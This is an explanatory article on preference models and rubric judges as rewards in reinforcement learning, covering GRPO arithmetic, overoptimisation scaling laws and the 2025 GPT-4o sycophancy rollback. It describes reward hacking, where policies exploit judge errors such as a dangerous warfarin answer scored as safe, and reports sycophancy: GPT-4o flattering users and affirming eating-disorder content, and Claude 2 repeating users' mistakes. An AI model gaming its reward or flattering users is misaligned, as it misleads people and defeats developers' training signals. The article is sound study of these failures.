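# Preference models and rubric judges as rewards for open-ended reinforcement learning: how they work, what they cost and how policies exploit them

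## How an open-ended answer is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes several different answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an update to the model's weights makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats with further prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, each sampled answer a *rollout* and the score the *reward*. Because the policy gets only the score and no worked answer to copy, whatever produces the score determines what the policy learns.

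For some tasks, a program can compute the reward. If the answer to a maths problem is 12, the program reads the last line of the rollout and returns 1 for "12" and 0 for anything else. For code, it runs the rollout against a set of tests. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek scored only the final answer and its format, not the reasoning, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

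In an invented example, a user asks a model, "My father is 71 and takes warfarin. His knee hurts. Can he have ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A good answer advises against the combination, explains why, suggests another way to treat the pain and lists the symptoms that mean a trip to hospital, all in language a worried relative can understand. An answer can meet some of these criteria and miss others, and two good answers may hardly share a sentence, so a program can't score them by matching strings. Another model, called the *judge*, scores them instead. Developers build judges in three main ways.

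### Three kinds of judge

A *preference model* learns from comparisons. A person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training penalises the preference model when it scores the other answer higher. During reinforcement learning, it takes the warfarin question and one rollout and returns a single number, say 1.7. That score is meaningful only in comparison with others, such as that of a lower-ranked rollout that scored 0.4. For the later R1 model, Guo and colleagues trained a preference model of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled because language models can favour an answer because of its position.

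The second way needs no comparisons. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the question and the rollout and asks for a *single grade*, for instance from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. On the warfarin question, it might return 7. The judge has to work out for itself what matters in an answer about blood thinners and combine it all into one number. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the known weaknesses of such judges: they tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves, they struggle with questions they could not answer, and they may give the same few grades repeatedly.

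A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, written in advance and usually specific to one prompt. The judge reads the prompt, the rollout and the rubric. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the finest-grained rubrics as lists of yes-or-no propositions, so the judge decides whether the rollout meets each criterion, not how well. In the simplest scheme, the reward is the share of the total weight that the rollout earns. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that RLVR is a special case of this scheme, in which the rubric has one criterion and a program checks it.

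A short rubric for the warfarin question might have four criteria with weights that add up to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. Here are four invented rollouts and the marks a careful judge would give them.

| Rollout | Advises against ibuprofen (3) | Explains the bleeding risk (2) | Suggests an alternative to discuss with a pharmacist (2) | Lists symptoms that need urgent care (3) | Score |
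|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mentions bleeding, but approves a few days of ibuprofen | no | yes | no | no | 0.2 |
| B: says no and explains why | yes | yes | no | no | 0.5 |
| C: says no and suggests an alternative | yes | no | yes | no | 0.5 |
| D: says no, explains why, lists the symptoms | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.8 |

B and C tie, although they have different gaps. A human reader could identify each answer's gap from the marks, but the policy's update uses only the last column.

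### From scores to an update

Many of the experiments with rubric rewards turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the rollout's *advantage*:

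advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The four warfarin rollouts scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.21, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update lowers the probability of text like rollout A and raises the probability of text like rollout D. It leaves B and C roughly where they were because, although they are decent answers, their scores equal the group mean. GRPO also caps how much changing a rollout's probability can improve the training objective, so that one lucky group does not move the policy too far.

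With this arithmetic, a judge can grade fairly and still give the policy nothing to learn from. If all four rollouts deserve 0.7 and the judge gives them that score, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, describes the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by it.) A judge's habit of grading almost everything 7 out of 10 would therefore do more harm in training, where it wastes the rollouts, than in an evaluation, where it would be a nuisance.

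A judge that scores every rollout too high by the same amount does no harm. Adding 0.2 to each of the four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. Only errors that differ from one rollout to the next affect them.

Even very small differences of that kind can matter, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches any spread to the same size. Four rollouts with scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 have the same advantages as the group above, −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If the 0.02 gap is noise, the policy learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this side effect as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness. Some researchers have proposed leaving the division out, but that gives less weight to hard questions on which only a few rollouts succeed, and those may be the ones worth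 learning from.

The update also uses *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. Developers compute it by dividing the probability of an answer the policy writes by that answer's probability under the starting model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over many such answers. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. If the starting model chose between two answers with equal probability and the policy now picks one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.37. GRPO as DeepSeek uses it subtracts a small multiple of this quantity from the objective to discourage the policy from moving too far. Developers choose the multiple. Guo and colleagues used only 0.001, and every 400 steps they reset the comparison model to the latest policy, so their penalty measured the distance from a recent version of the model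 rather than the original.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

Suppose that rollout A, which approves the ibuprofen, now closes by urging caution and mentioning "the warning signs above", though it lists none. A judge that takes this closing at face value wrongly ticks "advises against ibuprofen" and "lists symptoms that need urgent care", which raises A's score from 0.2 to 0.8. The group's scores are now 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training now reinforces the dangerous answer as strongly as the best one. It also discourages B and C, although both are safe and the judge marked them correctly.

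The score that the policy trains on is therefore a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality that the developers want, and the two can differ. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises the proxy without improving that quality, or while making it worse. It requires no intent, because the update makes high-scoring text more common even when the judge gave the high score by mistake.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a run of about 700 steps in which the reward from a helpfulness preference model rises while the policy's results on CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, get worse. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because it shows that the policy lost something the preference model wasn't measuring, but not that people would have liked its everyday answers less. DeepSeek's researchers still took the problem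 seriously enough to use the preference reward only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, and they used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks.

A policy may improve for a while before reward hacking begins, because at first the easiest way to score better is to answer better. Only later may it move into text that the judge overrates. *Overoptimisation* is training beyond that turning point, where the proxy reward keeps rising and true quality falls. Detecting the turning point requires a second measure of quality that the policy does not train on. For this measure, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators and plotted its scores against KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the finding that the gold score rises roughly with the square root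 of the KL divergence and then declines.

The usual way to check a judge for errors before training is to test it on a fixed set of answers. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, took about 3,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. For each prompt, they paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version, and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. This is a reasonable way to compare judges, but it measures errors only on existing answers, and training produces new ones.

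Suppose a phrase earns a top grade from the judge whatever else the answer contains, and the policy uses it once in a thousand answers. If the phrase is equally rare among the test answers, a test with 3,000 pairs contains only a handful of cases, and they barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts a step, 16 for each of 32 questions, so the phrase would appear about once every two steps. A rollout containing it would probably be alone at the top of its group. If the other fifteen tied, its advantage would be 3.9, the largest value possible in a group of 16, however narrow its lead. Training then makes the phrase slightly more common, so it earns reward more often. Once every rollout contains the phrase, it no longer earns an advantage, but any rollout without it falls below the group's mean.

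Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including flaws the judge misses. A flaw too rare to matter in a test can therefore become normal in the policy's writing. The KL penalty slows this drift, and stopping early limits it. Retraining the judge on the policy's newest answers can correct particular errors in its scoring, but it requires more computing, which Guo and colleagues gave as one reason for avoiding learned judges on reasoning tasks.

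A stronger judge would probably make fewer mistakes, but developers would have to pay for it on every rollout, and R1-Zero's 10,400 steps come to about 5.3 million rollouts. No team of doctors can read that many answers about warfarin, so a model has to read them. If the judge checks a ten-criterion rubric one criterion at a time, each answer takes ten calls. The expense pushes developers towards small, cheap judges. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to score 16 rollouts for every prompt. The drawback of a cheap judge is that the policy also trains on its mistakes.

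## Optimising against a learned preference model

The people who choose between pairs of answers for a preference model, usually paid labellers, give no scores, so training has to find scores that would account for their choices. The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by how they fare against each other:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

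The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To build the scorer, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs a probability for every possible next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to reduce a loss. For one comparison, it is

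loss = −log P(the chosen answer beats the rejected one)

The two warfarin answers scored 1.7 and 0.4, a difference of 1.3, which gives the first answer a 0.79 probability of winning. If the labeller chose the first answer, the loss is 0.24 and the update widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chose the second, the loss is 1.54 and the update narrows the gap almost four times as strongly. A model that gives every answer the same score, which is equivalent to guessing, has a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

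The formula also works when labellers disagree. If three out of four choose A, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.1 higher than the alternative's, which corresponds to a 0.75 probability that a labeller chooses A.

### How often people and preference models agree

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for later work. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts using about 65,000 comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their team of about 40 labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and a preference model trained on them in shuffled order overfitted within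 a single pass through the data. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

Labellers often disagree, which limits how well any model can predict them. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labellers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers judged a subset themselves and agreed with the labellers 77% of the time and with each other 73%. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed, so at least some of the disagreement did not come from fixed differences in taste.

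Stiennon and colleagues then checked their larger preference model, with 6.7 billion parameters, against the labellers on several kinds of summary.

| Source of both summaries | Two labellers agree | Labeller and preference model agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained to imitate human summaries | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B model trained to imitate human summaries | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% |
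| 6.7B model summarising news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% |

Ouyang and colleagues found similar rates of agreement for general requests. Their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. To test whether a preference model predicts only the preferences of the labellers it was trained on, they split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time and the training groups' choices 72.4% of the time.

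By this measure, a preference model predicts a labeller about as well as another labeller does. Agreement is lowest for the policy trained with reinforcement learning, probably because its summaries are more similar in quality, although the human figure in that row has a standard error of almost six points. An agreement rate also does not distinguish random errors, which partly cancel out in training, from systematic ones, which accumulate.

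### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

Training against preference models worked well at first. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3B-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, labellers preferred answers from a 1.3B-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

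Stiennon and colleagues tested how long such gains last by training policies against an earlier version of their preference model with a range of KL penalties and asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the penalty weakened, human ratings first rose, then fell increasingly below what the preference model's scores predicted. Eventually, higher scores went with lower human ratings. One heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies behind the paper's main results. The researchers described its summaries as long, poor and full of oddities, but said they still gave the rough gist of the post.

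Measuring this decline in detail would have taken a lot of labelling, because each policy needs its own human comparisons. The training data alone had already taken labellers thousands of hours.

### Two curves for the rise and fall

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided that expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the people with a model. This gold model, InstructGPT's 6B preference model, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy preference models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the other 10,000 for testing. Since the gold labels were consistent, the proxies' errors could not come from labellers contradicting each other.

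The researchers then pushed up the proxy score in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* involves no training: the policy writes n answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means harder optimisation, and the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gain in gold score, R, followed two formulas:

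best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises early on, and b sets how quickly further optimisation cancels the gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The table below shows an illustrative best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in quality (R) |
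|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Sampling 16 answers achieves 90% of the possible gain. Quality peaks at d = a/2b = 2, or about 150 answers, and beyond that, extra answers mostly increase the chance of selecting one that the proxy scores too highly. At d = a/b = 4, choosing among 24 million answers is no better than taking the first. Nobody would sample that many, so the practical danger is going slightly past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

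With the same two constants, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at a d of about 20, or a KL divergence of about 400. The real constants differ between the methods, so these figures are only illustrative, but reinforcement learning did need far more KL divergence for a given improvement. Each training step starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. The same KL divergence, such as 10, can therefore reflect a lot of optimisation by one method and very little by the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

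They offer two explanations for the shape of the curves. The first is ordinary noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus a random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to have positive errors. Under simple assumptions, the real share of an apparent gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error, so half the gain is real if the two variances are equal. This kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks, but can't make quality fall.

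Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, a proxy may learn that more length is always better. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them, but the proxy keeps rewarding it.

Average scores change smoothly as the number of answers grows, but scores on individual questions can jump. One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked a sponge, which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. With 100 answers, it picked a tornado (0.90 and −0.34), and with 30,000, a pothole (0.95 and 0.55). The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, which most people would not do. It has errors of its own, and the experiment can't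 detect a policy exploiting them. Gao and colleagues name this gap between the gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of the work.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies helped. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, while for reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted every proxy size. In the best-of-n illustration, halving b to 0.125 would double both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs. Policy size affected the curve less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B one because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

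More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons barely reduced the loss, from 0.686 after one pass to 0.684 after four, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula relating the amount of data to a and b.

Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Penalised policies followed the same gold curve as the others and settled at an earlier point, as if training had stopped early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, choosing the strength of a penalty is as hard as choosing when to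 stop, because both depend on knowing where the gold score peaks.

Retraining the preference model on fresh labels as the policy changes should help more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new preference model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gain. With the illustrative constants and d = 10, four rounds would raise the gain from 4.2 to 7.7. They did not test this prediction. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it must fail if the rounds become too short. Developers would also have to pay for new human labels each round.

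### Length and other learned habits

Stiennon and colleagues tested their preference models for specific errors using specially made pairs, and found that the 6.7B model undervalued brevity. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary longer, the model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, and human judges preferred it equally often. When an edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 66% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

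In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers are not asking for advice. The 1.3B preference model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time, probably because about two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, where such a question is often appropriate. The 6.7B model did so only a quarter of the time, but it scored a title pasted in twice above the same title pasted once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. A larger preference model may therefore be better overall and still have weaknesses that a smaller one lacks.

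A policy can make a habit of anything that labellers or users tend to favour, including flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Length is the easiest of these features to measure, and researchers have tried to correct for it. Stiennon and colleagues' policies had learned to write longer summaries than the human ones, so the team fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from the summaries' relative lengths and the policies that wrote them. With length held equal, the model estimated that their 6.7B policy's win rate against human-written summaries would drop by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Differences in length explained about a third of that policy's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

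This adjustment makes the evaluation fairer but does not change the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments that added a length correction to the training objective of direct alignment algorithms, which update a policy directly from preference pairs without a separate preference model. Even without that model, the algorithms' win rates, with GPT-4 as judge, followed Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. The length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that a policy that can no longer gain from length exploits some other feature instead, which would be harder to spot.

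Ensembles are a more general remedy. Developers train several preference models and reward the policy with their average score, or with the lowest one, so that an answer has to score well with all of them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites three earlier papers as evidence that ensembles and similarly cautious scoring methods can reduce overoptimisation. However, ensembles can only help with errors that their members don't share. Stiennon and colleagues' two preference models agreed with each other on 79% of one set of summary pairs, but with labellers on only 66% and 71%. Inconsistent labels account for some of that difference, and shared errors, such as a bias towards length, may account for the rest.

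### Newer models, and what benchmark accuracy predicts

The experiments of 2020 and 2022 used GPT-3 and models like it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT repeated the synthetic set-up with newer ones. A 70B preference model played the part of the people, and the proxies were Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts served as training data. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

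√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Depending on the setting, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

The argument behind it models training as picking the best of many answers whose quality varies at random. If a policy can move at most a distance K from its starting point, its gain is at most proportional to √K, which matches the early rise Gao and colleagues saw. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The best of N random draws exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations, so the most a policy can gain from the comparisons grows only with √log M. Once K passes log M, the data can't support further improvement, and moving further risks overoptimisation.

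This is the relation to data that was missing in 2022, and it is discouraging. Doubling the data from 90,000 to 180,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 3%, leaving aside a constant for how far comparisons carry over between prompts. Aouad and colleagues ran a narrower test than the original, using only best-of-n sampling and a method that directly reweights the starting model's answers. They confirmed the early rise for newer models but did not test the shape of the fall in a long reinforcement learning run.

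Few developers have a gold model to plot such curves with, so developers usually compare preference models by their accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of answer pairs a model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that this accuracy may be misleading if the policy's answers during training differ much from those in the benchmark.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces one of these benchmarks, reports that accuracy is a good guide to performance in best-of-n sampling. High accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good performance in reinforcement learning. The difference makes sense because best-of-n sampling has a small KL divergence from the starting model, so its answers are ones that model could plausibly have written. The paper advises developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring preference model in their own set-up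 instead of downloading the model itself.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that more accurate judges can train worse policies. In its creative-writing experiments, judges read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. At every size from 0.6B to 14B, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32B reference judge on a fixed set of story pairs. During training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and an update made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. When the reference judge compared the policies' stories, the policy trained with the immediate-answer judge reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings.

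When the judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the immediate-answer judge reached a peak rating of 961, on a scale like the one used in chess, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. By step 460, the latter had dropped to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had no special training. Some half-trained versions of the reasoning judge also produced better policies than the finished version, which was more accurate.

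Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The reference judge had learned from Reddit votes, which it predicted 79% of the time. It was also an immediate-answer judge trained by the same method as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their quirks and overrate the policies that learned from them. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment is therefore a better argument against choosing a judge by accuracy alone than against judges that reason.

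The effect of judge size was closer to the 2022 results. Increasing the size of immediate-answer judges continued to improve the 4B policy they trained, even when the judges were larger than the policy.

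## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattery

Paid labellers supply the comparisons for many preference models, but OpenAI also collects judgements from ChatGPT users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, after training it partly on those clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

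OpenAI published a short account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on 29 April and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

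Users had complained all weekend. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger for a user posing as someone with an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

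The rollback did not remove all of this behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

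### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

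An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. A user asks whether to spend their savings on a soggy cereal cafe. One rollout candidly explains why the cafe would probably fail, and another calls the idea brilliant. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5. A second signal, which predicts whether the user will click thumbs-up, scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The policy trains on a weighted sum:

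reward = primary score + w × thumbs score

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | candid |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | candid |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 | tie |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | flattering |

The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.3 higher and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher, so the flattering answer gets the higher total reward once w exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If the training method were GRPO and these were the only two rollouts, the candid answer would have an advantage of +1 at a weight of 0.59 and −1 at 0.61, because GRPO would rescale even a tiny difference in reward to the same size.

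Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. If a developer adds a signal with a weight of 0.4 that scores the answers the same way the thumbs signal does, the candid answer still wins, 0.96 to 0.86. If the developer adds two such signals, the candid answer loses, 1.12 to 1.22.

OpenAI did not publish its real weights, what produced its primary signal, or how it turned clicks into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from another project, describes one way to turn clicks into a reward. A model learns to predict whether an answer will receive a "love" reaction, and the policy trains on that prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Every answer without a reaction of this kind counts as a zero, so the model learns what makes people click, which may not be what helps them.

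Outsiders therefore can't verify the explanation, which OpenAI called an early assessment. The company said that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account, in which teams inside the company identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked.

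### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI runs each update on fixed sets of test questions before releasing it, and the results for this one generally looked good. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

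According to OpenAI, the A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the source of the new reward. A policy that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people would therefore do well on that measure. The tests also compared answers side by side and tracked usage, but flattery could improve those results too.

The update probably was an improvement when judged by what users like at the time. OpenAI said its mistake was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

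People who tested the model by talking to it were less impressed. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI went with the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

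None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### Why people's feedback rewards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found a preference for agreement in the data that developers train on. The researchers had GPT-4 label how the answers differed in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's human comparison data, using 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest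 predictors that people would prefer an answer. However, no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The same researchers tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the preference model scored two answers to a user who had stated the misconception, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. When the correction gave no explanation, the preference model scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another preference model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also usually preferred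 the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging someone else's claim.

Such a bias doesn't always make the trained policy more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model for best-of-n sampling, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and praised arguments they said they liked.

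Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when each result should occur. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with it, and let β be the strength of the optimisation, which increases as the KL penalty weakens. When β is small,

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

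For example, if p is 0.2, β is 0.5 and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average, the probability of agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. If p is only 0.01, it rises by about a quarter of a point, because training has few agreeing answers to reinforce when the model almost never agrees with a falsehood. The formula is less accurate under strong optimisation, where a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make agreement more likely even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

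Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models reward agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The overall effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends on which prompts developers use as well as on the judge.

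Thumbs data may be especially prone to this bias because the ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up is often the person who holds the false belief. A crowd worker with no stake in the belief may still notice the error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards learned from feedback are more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, but they did not test this.

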